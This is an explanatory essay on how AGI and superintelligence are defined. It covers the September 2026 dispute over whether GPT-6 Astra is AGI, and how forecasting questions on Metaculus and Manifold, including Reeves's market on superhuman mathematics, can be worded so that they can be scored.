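# Superhuman mathematics and AGI: whether one implies the other, and how to define AGI and superintelligence so that forecasts can be scored

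## What AGI, superintelligence and "AGI-complete" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly human-level ability across a very wide range of cognitive work. Superintelligence, or ASI, is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Most people who work on AI would accept both descriptions, but they disagree about how wide the range has to be, which humans to compare the machine with, and what would count as evidence. In September 2026, executives, critics and researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether the same system qualified.

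### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released that system, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reprints an account of the press briefing held beforehand. At the briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

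OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips. On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X without qualification that AGI had arrived. His post, which The Tribune quotes in *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, gives the number of chips, the years since ChatGPT and the number of chips due next, but doesn't define AGI.

Whether Brockman had a definition in mind is less clear. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the body behind the field's conference and journal, quotes him as saying that personally "I do think we're there". It finds no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. But according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which the outlet gives as systems generally smarter than humans. Hindustan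 Times' *GPT-6 Astra* instead quotes the charter as saying autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet the first definition but not the second if it reasoned better than nearly everyone but could do little paid work, for instance because it forgot each customer overnight.

Huang stated no basis for his September claim, but he had also announced AGI in March of that year, and that time he had a criterion. In an interview, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed that an AGI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang said this had already been achieved, because Fridman had said a billion and had not said forever. On that reading, a company that failed within months could still meet the criterion.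 Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

The bluntest denial came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Before the release, he wrote in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that the model was amazing but that he saw no reason to think it was AGI, since skill at some kinds of mathematics does not guarantee skill at anything else. After Huang's post, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions", and Fortune (2026) reports that he asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, because Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, though The Next Web notes that this does not make his claim false.

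The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang, but for different reasons. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies the firm's August 2025 criteria, which describe AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. Forrester deserves credit for setting these criteria thirteen months in advance, but they are easy to meet. The first stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, and Forrester concedes that Astra does not retain what it learns after a session ends. Many people would call such a system useful but not general.

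The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks. It found that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and that several of the proposed tests had not yet been run on Astra.

### The earlier argument in Nature

The dispute began before Astra. In early 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who argued that existing LLMs were AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account of the comment for the university, they wanted to judge machines by the kind of evidence people use to judge one another's intelligence, arranged in three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems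 in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery. They argued that LLMs had met the first two and that hardly any human meets the third. They also rejected some of the usual requirements for AGI. In their view, a machine need not be free of error or master every field, since no human is or does, and Stephen Hawking's case suggests that intelligence does not depend on motor ability.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that this confuses scores with what they are supposed to measure, since very different processes can produce the same output. In one experiment they describe, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their classifications often agreed, but where evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models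 tended to give confident answers. They also cite economic studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI had modest effects on work and productivity.

The economic studies predate the systems now in dispute, so they are weak evidence against Astra. The point about process is a stronger objection because it concerns what any test can establish. But if no set of outputs could ever settle the matter, an outside observer could not tell when AGI had arrived, and forecasts of its arrival could not be scored. The news experiment suggests a way around this problem, because the difference in process showed up in behaviour once the experimenters looked at confidence as well as verdicts. Critics who believe that present systems lack something can usually be asked to name a task that would reveal it.

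### Where the word came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, describes how a second group arrived at the phrase independently. By about 2000, "artificial intelligence" covered chess programs and spam filters. In 2001, some researchers who wanted to return to the field's original goal, a machine with the whole of human intelligence, planned a book. They rejected "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" as titles, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on a mailing list. Around 2005, Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used the phrase first, and the others confirmed it. The book, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio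 Pennachin, appeared in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

Goertzel and his circle used "general" to mean the opposite of "narrow", not "very clever". In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be asked for almost anything. Human level is then an arbitrary point on the scale of ability, and a superintelligence is both far above that point and highly general, which is roughly Nick Bostrom's definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean ASI, and Chen and Forrester make the same complaint. Some of the disagreement over Astra arises because some people use "AGI" to ask whether the system is general, and others to ask whether it outdoes the experts.

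### Three families of definition

Definitions by **ability** describe what the system is capable of in general. The best-known formal one, which Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, measures an agent's success at reaching goals across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula captures breadth precisely, but it can't be used to decide whether a system has reached AGI, because no procedure can compute K in general and no value of Υ marks the human level. Later definitions based on ability are less precise and list faculties or tiers of performance, as Chen and his co-authors do.

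A definition by **tasks done** requires a system to do a list or a share of particular jobs, rather than to have a general capacity. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Brockman's own description from earlier in 2026, when he put OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way, is also of this type. He expects AI that can handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, while remaining uneven, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

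The third family looks at **economic effect**: paid work replaced, revenue earned, companies built. Fridman's billion-dollar company is a crude member of it.

A system can meet a definition of AGI based on capability without meeting one based on economic effect, and vice versa. If the law reserved diagnosis for licensed humans, a machine could match every doctor on every case without displacing any of them. A cheap and mediocre system could eliminate a large trade if its customers cared mostly about price. OpenAI's charter combines both kinds of definition, since "outperform" describes performance on tasks and "economically valuable" selects those tasks by their price.

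### "AI-complete" and "AGI-complete"

A task is called "AGI-complete" if it seems so demanding that a machine able to do it would also be able to do everything else. The word "complete" comes from the theory of computation, where it has an exact meaning.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take very long. One example is whether a van can visit fifty addresses and return within 300 kilometres, since checking a proposed route only requires adding up the distances. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can be quickly rewritten as a case of it with the same answer. The van problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for timetabling, circuit layout and thousands of other problems.

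In the 1980s AI researchers borrowed the suffix from "NP-complete" and called a problem *AI-complete* if solving it seemed as hard as building a full artificial intelligence. Translation was a stock example, because choosing the right word sometimes requires knowing how the world works. "AGI-complete" applies the same idea to AGI. But nobody has defined the class of all cognitive tasks the way theorists defined NP, or shown how to turn every task in that class into a translation problem, so calling a task AGI-complete is a conjecture.

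Someone who calls a task "AGI-complete" is making one of two conjectures. The first is that the task *requires* AGI, so any system that does it is already an AGI. The second is that the task *yields* AGI, meaning that somebody could turn a system that does it into an AGI with a limited amount of further work, even if the system itself is narrow. NP-completeness resembles the second, because a program that routes vans can draw up timetables only after someone adds a procedure for translating timetabling problems into routing problems.

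A task that requires AGI also yields AGI, because any system that does it is already AGI, but a task can yield AGI without requiring it. Let S be the date of the first system that does the task, A the date of the first AGI, and d the time needed to convert that system into AGI. If the task requires AGI, then A ≤ S. If it only yields AGI, then A ≤ S + d, and anyone who claims this should estimate d and the parts to be added. Without a limit on d, the claim is uninformative, because any system could be turned into AGI with enough further work.

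Agüera y Arcas's use of the term shows how easy it is to conflate the two conjectures. He told Musser that language is AGI-complete, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to much broader abilities, partly because it can use other software where it is weak. That is the second conjecture. He also holds that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, which is the first. Musser counters that people with brain damage can lose language and still calculate, play chess and compose. This shows that language and reasoning can separate in humans, but leaves open whether they separate in an LLM. Agüera y Arcas says they do not.

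### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and indicators

A condition is *necessary* for AGI if any system that fails it is not AGI. For example, a machine that cannot follow a page of plain written instructions is not AGI under any definition in this debate, though many machines that can follow them are not AGI either. A condition is *sufficient* if any system that meets it is AGI. A system that could do every desk job in the world as well as the people who hold it, including jobs invented after its training ended, would satisfy every definition based on ability or tasks. It might still fail an economic definition that requires employers to have hired it. The two terms are easy to confuse because "this task requires AGI" makes *AGI* necessary for the task, which is the same as making *success at the task* sufficient for AGI.

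Most of what people cite is an *indicator*, which is neither of these and only changes the odds. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles on which Astra did very well. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, said it was not claiming AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called success on it impressive but not proof of AGI, despite the test's name. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors similarly say that a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks, but that doing well on them is not enough to establish general intelligence.

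The more often systems that are not AGI pass a test, the less a pass should raise anyone's estimate that a system is AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a new model a 10% chance of being AGI, that an AGI would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and that a lesser system would pass 5% of the time. A pass raises the 10% to about 68%. If developers train towards the test until lesser systems pass half the time, a pass raises the 10% to only about 17%. A benchmark that looks decisive at launch can therefore become weak evidence once laboratories train towards it, even if its questions stay the same.

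### Formal proofs and proof assistants

Mathematics has a claim to be a better test than most, because its answers can be checked to an unusual standard. A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements in an artificial language, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step mechanically. Lean is the one most in use among mathematicians, and a complete proof in it can be two lines long:

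```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem: for any propositions p and q, given a proof h of "p and q", "q and p" follows. The second line proves it by taking the two halves of h in the opposite order. If the author forgets to reverse them, Lean rejects the file because it finds a proof of p where it needs a proof of q. Lean applies the same check whether a professor or a machine wrote the lines. It cannot check whether the first line expresses what its author meant, so a person still has to read the statement even when nobody reads the proof.

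## What a definition must state before a forecast can be scored

A forecast can be scored only after its author has said what would count as its coming true, just as Lean can check a proof only after someone has written down exactly what the theorem states. Many predictions about AGI leave out that criterion.

### The clarity test

Decision analysis, which applies probability to practical choices, has a standard check for this. Ronald Howard, who named the field in the 1960s, asked people to imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but exercises no judgement. A question passes the *clarity test* if the clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what it meant. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein's *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975) uses the price of wheat as an example. Nobody can look up "the price of wheat" without knowing the quantity,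 variety, day and exchange, but the closing price of 10,000 bushels of durum wheat on a given day at the Chicago Board of Trade is a single number.

The question "Will there be AGI by the end of 2026?" fails the clairvoyant test. A clairvoyant who knew every answer GPT-6 Astra will ever give and every job it will take over would still have to ask whose definition of AGI applies. Given the same facts, Chen and his co-authors would say yes and Marcus would say no.

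Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose Ann and Ben each give 70% to "AGI by the end of 2026":

If the answer is yes: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

If the answer is no: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

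If Ann meant Chen's tiers and Ben meant a system that can take over nearly all remote jobs, Ann could score 0.09 and Ben 0.49, even though they gave the same probability and were judged on the same machines. If neither stated a definition, both can claim the 0.09 in January.

A vague term also distorts the probability before any scoring. A forecaster might be 95% sure that some system will meet a loose definition by the deadline, but only 5% sure that one will meet a strict definition. If the forecaster also guesses that there is a 72% chance the judge will use the loose definition, the overall probability is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05, or about 70%. Readers could mistake this for doubt about the technology, when nearly all of the doubt is about which definition the judge will use.

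### What has to be written down

A definition of AGI has to settle about a dozen things before a clairvoyant could apply it.

| Item | What can go wrong if the question leaves it open |
|---|---|
| The system | Someone adds up the results of three models, each of which passes one part, and claims a pass. |
| The tasks | One side counts physical work and the other counts only work at a computer. |
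| The human comparator | "Better than humans" could mean better than an average adult, a professional or the best person alive. |
| The pass mark | "Most tasks" could mean 51% or 99%. |
| Reliability | One judge accepts a single success, and another wants nine in ten. |
| Cost and time | A system passes by spending $1 million on a task that a person does in an afternoon. |
| Human help | An expert picks the best of fifty answers, or supplies the hint that matters. |
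| Public access | A laboratory announces a pass by a model that nobody outside can try. |
| Evidence | A press release supports a yes, but no independent group has repeated the result. |
| Who decides | The judge has a bet on the outcome, or disappears. |
| The deadline | A system passes in December, and outsiders confirm it in March. |
| A lost or altered test | The organiser closes or revises the test before anyone passes it. |

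Several of these failures have happened on Manifold, a website where anyone can open a play-money prediction market and the person who opens it usually decides the result. The creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, so the traders had to discuss which rules to use. One proposal was to copy *AGI When?*, a market on when a system will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, but that market's description refers to two sets of rules for the test and doesn't choose between them. Traders in the first market also disagreed about whether an AI that could do remote jobs would count as AGI, because one thought it must also learn quickly from experience.

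Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of candidate questions for forecasters, instead has a "resolution council" decide many of its questions, which helps only if somebody can find a council willing to do the work.

Even one careful person can write both clear and unclear criteria in the same list. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks earlier predictions about that year. One clear criterion was that AI should solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems met it with perfect scores. An unclear one was that AI should write a text adventure that the forecaster considers as good as the admired game *Counterfeit Monkey*. The forecaster asked two AI models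 about this criterion, and both answered that no system had met it yet.

### Metaculus's two questions on general AI

Metaculus, a site where users submit probability distributions and earn points for accuracy, has two long-running questions on general AI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces its rules. Each question requires a single system to meet four criteria.

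| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; one demonstration is enough |
| Knowledge or reasoning | 90% or more on a robust Winograd Schema Challenge | 90% on average across the subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and at least 75% in each |
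| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | 90% at the first attempt on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test |
| Game or robotics | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |
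| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person could easily do all four | At least some people could do all four |

A Winograd schema is a sentence in which the reader needs everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, and the SAT is an American college entrance exam. The system must also be "unified", so it must be able, for example, to explain its exam answers or report on its progress in the game. This rules out a combination of four specialised programs. A demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers can settle either question. The question's author and two AI experts of his choice can vote on any dispute.

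These rules cover more of the checklist than most claims about AGI do, but they rely on the Loebner contest, which is no longer held. In the contest, which began in 1990, judges chatted with a program and a person at the same time and tried to tell which was which. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reports that it was last held in 2019, in a changed format without judges. The Metaculus criterion remains usable because it includes the words "of the type that would win". A companion question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), had no such wording and opened two years after the last contest. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous", so none of its five forecasters was judged right or wrong.

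Readers of the "weakly general" criteria also disagree about how many AI has met. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that only the Atari game remains. He credits the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* considers the Turing test the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail, so GPT-4.5's success in a different test may not be enough. Outsiders can't check the limit on SAT papers in the training data, because developers train on much of the public web and rarely publish a full list of what they used. Developers also have little reason to spend money on an Atari game from 1984. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already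 possible* remarked that it would be amusing if a text-based system failed on that technicality. In the comments on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, another reader warned that the four tasks were already almost solved, and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work.

*Forecasting AGI* criticizes the "general AI" question as both too strict and too weak. A system might do every intellectual task that people do but be unable to build the model car, so the question would stay open even after AGI had arrived by many people's definition. The question could also be too weak, because a system might meet all four criteria and still be unable to replace remote workers.

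The wording has also changed while people were forecasting. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps the 90% average on MMLU but drops the minimum of 75% in each subject. There was a good case for dropping the minimum, because Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that answered that subject correctly might therefore have missed the minimum. But forecasts from before and after the change use slightly different criteria, and a chart that joins them doesn't show the difference. Metaculus still lists both questions as open, with median forecasts of 2027 and 2030.

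### Reeves's market on superhuman mathematics

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter *AGI Friday*, opened the Manifold market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*. It starts from the broad idea that AI can solve any problem that fits on a piece of paper and that a team of Fields medallists could solve. A clairvoyant would still need to ask many questions about what this means, and Reeves has added a list of answers.

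The problem has to fit on one readable page, so nobody can defeat the AI by handing it an impenetrable manuscript, though it may cite any peer-reviewed paper as background. Reeves excludes research taste, the ability to choose questions worth asking, because the market is about solving problems. One trader objected that an AI could write 300 papers for a leading journal by constructing counterexamples and still not replace mathematicians. The trader said he would resolve that case as no, but Reeves replied that the market doesn't require mathematicians to become obsolete.

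Under Reeves's other answers, a rare failure counts against the AI only if it comes from a lack of mathematical brilliance, so failing a trick question doesn't count. The AI must also beat the best humans on cost and speed, and if necessary Reeves will look for an authoritative figure for the market value of mathematicians' time. The public doesn't need access to the system, but he will delay the decision if a laboratory's claim is in doubt.

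The hardest case is a system that solves a famous open problem but regularly fails on problems that amateurs can solve. Reeves would then ask whether a human with the same abilities would be the greatest mathematician, or the greatest raw prodigy, of all time. This is a sensible way to think about uneven ability, but it puts judgement back into the rules. The clairvoyant would know every problem the system had solved and still not know whether Reeves would call it the greatest. He has also changed the wording of this passage from "human mathematicians" in a July 2025 copy of the Manifold page to "amateur human mathematicians" in the October copy.

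Manifold's *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025) is run by a mathematics professor at Toronto who has promised not to bet in it. The title covers all areas of research, but the rule requires AI only to outperform most professional mathematicians, which is a much lower bar. Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* compares the chance that a public AI system will solve a typical open conjecture within a fixed time with the chance that a mathematician without AI will do so. This criterion is precise in form, but the market's creator, a doctoral student, has to estimate both probabilities because nobody can observe them directly.

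Reeves's market stood at 19% in October 2025. The latest available price is 26%, from June 2026, three months before the release of Astra. It comes from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party listing, which showed 107 traders and the market still open.

The price is not the chance that AI will solve mathematics at this level by 2030. Reeves will cancel the bets if AGI arrives first, so the price covers only the futures in which that doesn't happen. Let P(M) be the chance that superhuman problem solving arrives before both 2030 and AGI, and P(G) the chance that AGI arrives first:

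price = P(M) / (1 − P(G))

If traders put P(G) at 30%, a price of 26% corresponds to a P(M) of about 18%. The condition also means that whether the market can resolve yes depends on the sense of "AGI-complete". If this level of mathematics *requires* AGI, the market can never resolve yes, because any system that qualified would already be an AGI. If it only *yields* AGI after further work, the market can resolve yes before that work produces AGI.

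So the bet on mathematics also depends on a definition of AGI. In the comments, Reeves defines it as automating essentially all human labour that people can do over the internet. He gives more detail in a second market, Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, where the standard is a "drop-in remote worker". Anyone hiring for a remote job should prefer the AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for choosing a person. An employer could do better with a human only by paying a fortune for a rare superstar or saving money by hiring someone barely literate. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count, though a slower one might if it were cheap enough.

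Reeves makes the Turing test neither necessary nor sufficient. A capable system might fail it by refusing to lie about being a machine, while a weaker one might stay coherent for a few hours without being able to plan over weeks. (He also suggested a remedy for the honest machine: have the human participants pretend to be machines too.)

The definition still lacks a pass mark. Reeves has considered comparing the AI with the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country, or using the levels in a Google DeepMind paper (competent, expert and virtuoso), but has not settled on a standard. He calls the definition a work in progress and asks people not to trade yet, though some have. Until he finishes it, traders in the mathematics market can't be sure which events would cancel their bets. Reeves bets in both markets himself, but promises to explain his reasoning and to let someone else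 make the final decision if needed. One trader still sold their entire position, saying that people shouldn't bet where the result needs a judgement call.

### How measuring conditions change the verdict

A published score can depend heavily on how someone measured it. For example, ARC Prize tested Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each puzzle, returns its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other models. If a forecaster had asked whether any system would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, without naming a harness, the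 results of a single day would have supported both answers.

The test itself can also be wrong. Reeves's rules require an AI to max out FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected edition that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the answer key is wrong for a share e of the problems, a perfect mathematician scores only 1 − e. Not every error in a problem makes the key wrong, so e may have been well below 42%, but a score near 100% could still have been impossible on the old edition. The hardest tier also shrank from 50 problems to 43, so a forecasting question that relies on FrontierMath should name the edition.

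This is a particular problem for questions with long deadlines. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction. Both Metaculus questions are due to close around 2200.

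### The objection that AGI cannot be defined

Some critics think better wording will not solve the problem. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms such as "art" or "democracy" that competent people keep disputing because applying them also makes a value judgement. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that "AGI" has several features of such terms, but does not claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. If so, more evidence about what AI systems can do will not end the dispute over what counts as AGI.

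The paper tests this by applying rival definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological test profiles, efficiency in learning new skills, or levels of depth and breadth. The economic definitions could not be applied without evidence about labour, and a sixth position rejected the yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that independent raters still have to repeat it, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight. The arguments over Astra add support for the broader point that definitions can disagree about the same system.

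The usual reply is that a forecast of AGI needs only a stipulated criterion, and people can forecast whether it will be met without agreeing that it deserves the name. People disagree about what poverty is, but they can still forecast how many people will live on less than a stated income. Similarly, a clairvoyant could say whether a system will explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* without settling what intelligence is.

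This answers the objection as far as scoring goes, but it doesn't show that the scored forecast will be useful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability marks a sudden change in AI's effects, which depend on how people adopt and use it over many years. In their view, a government or company would learn little about what to do next even from a justified declaration of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), object that sharing the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about values. They want researchers to name more specific goals.

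Both arguments count against forecasting "AGI" as one great event, but not against forecasting a particular capability or a particular change in employment. The demand for specific goals is close to what the clarity test requires. But the arguments also show that choosing a criterion is not neutral. Aguilera Briones wants every definition to come with a record of who wrote it, what they stand to gain, who certifies the result and who may revise the rules. A company that profits if the answer is yes might still write a good criterion, but readers should know who wrote it.

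Even a perfect definition would not make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when the definition is fixed. Their remaining disagreement is about the world, and scoring their forecasts can help resolve it.

### What an easily settled criterion leaves out

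Criteria that are easier to settle tend to capture less of AGI. Company announcements are among the easiest. A Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release resolved no. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* put the chance of an official AGI announcement before 2027 at 10 to 12% for each of four laboratories. Such markets measure what companies choose to announce. Even these markets can be hard to settle, since traders could argue for months about whether Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing were an official announcement.

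In *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, Reeves challenged readers to find a mathematical problem that he could solve but that none of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could. He gave a 67% chance that nobody would find one. This narrow test specifies the systems and the human they are compared with, and one valid example would settle it. But if nobody finds one, that would be little evidence of whether the systems can match a team of Fields medallists.

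Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* does something similar for remote work. The index measures the share of projects for which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the human standard, and the market resolves to the first year in which the official public leaderboard shows 80%. However, a system could reach 80% on separate projects without being able to hold a job for a year, and that ability is much of what Reeves means by a remote worker.

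Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* leaves the meaning of AGI to the public. Its creator planned to ask users each year whether AGI had existed in the previous year, and to resolve the question to the first year that got a majority. This lets the definition change with how people use the word, but forecasters have to predict those changes as well as changes in technology.

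A forecaster who wants both precision and relevance can publish the chance that a system meets a precise criterion and the chance that a system meeting it would also be what the reader cares about. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* addresses the second. In April 2026, it gave a 76% chance that the criteria of the "general AI" question would prove too weak. Only seven people had traded in it, and its result depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

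## Whether solving all of mathematics would amount to AGI

Reeves's market can resolve yes only if a machine can solve problems as well as a team of Fields medallists without already being an AGI. Some people doubt this is possible, because so much other work seems to reduce to mathematics. The answer depends on how much mathematics the machine can do, and people use "superhuman mathematics" for several very different levels of ability.

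### Five grades of mathematical ability

The least demanding definition comes from Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton. *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (Mols, 2025) reports a talk in which Arora described the set of all possible theorems, of which humans have proved only a part, and said that a superhuman AI mathematician "is one that can prove more theorems than humans have". Under a literal reading, a short program that prints 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on, with a proof of each line, would qualify within minutes. Arora presumably meant harder theorems, so a forecast that uses his definition needs to specify which theorems count.

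Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center requires much more in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. The system he describes takes a problem and returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, if a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years.

*Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians* (Yang, Mulat and Chen, 2026) reports that Kyler Siegel, a geometer at the University of Southern California, defines mathematical superintelligence as a machine that does essentially every part of mathematics, including research, unambiguously better than any human. He allows for both a machine that does better still when a person works with it and one to which a person adds nothing. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of the profession, calls a narrower claim the "Solved Axiom":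 AI alone can solve any problem that a human and an AI can solve together. The speaker who introduces the axiom doubts that it is true now or will be in the foreseeable future.

Machines could surpass people at proving things years before they surpass them at all of mathematics. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman thinks machines might be better than people at proving things within two years, and at every aspect of mathematics within five. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced in the same week that he was joining OpenAI.

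| Grade | What the system must do | What it may still be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| More theorems than humans (Arora) | Prove more theorems than people have proved | Prove a particular theorem that somebody wants |
| Set problems (Reeves) | Solve any one-page problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve | Choose problems worth solving |
| Ten years' work in hours (Hilton) | Settle within hours what a mathematician could settle in about ten years | Settle anything that would take a mathematician longer, or develop a new theory unasked |
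| All of mathematics (Siegel) | Do essentially every part of the subject, including research, better than any person | Find short proofs that no mathematical insight leads to |
| Total mathematical superintelligence | Find a proof or disproof of any statement that has one of feasible length | Choose problems, or explain the answers |

Total mathematical superintelligence is much harder to reach than the other grades, because it involves no comparison with people. Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes of about 309 digits each and publishes the product, N. For any number M, the statement "N has a divisor between 1 and M" has a short proof if it is true, namely the divisor, and a short disproof if it is false, namely the full factorisation of N. A total mathematical superintelligence would therefore have to settle every such statement, and it could find the primes by settling about a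 thousand of them, halving the range each time. Much of the internet's encryption relies on nobody being able to factor numbers like N. Hilton's system wouldn't have to, because no mathematician could do it in ten years.

A system that can't factor such numbers is not a total mathematical superintelligence, even if it has proved famous conjectures, so forecasters can use factoring as a check. Passing the check would not show that a system is one, since a large quantum computer could also factor these numbers without being able to prove theorems in general.

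### What Gödel and Turing ruled out

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a computer could list them, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them. A well-known example for the standard axioms of set theory is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

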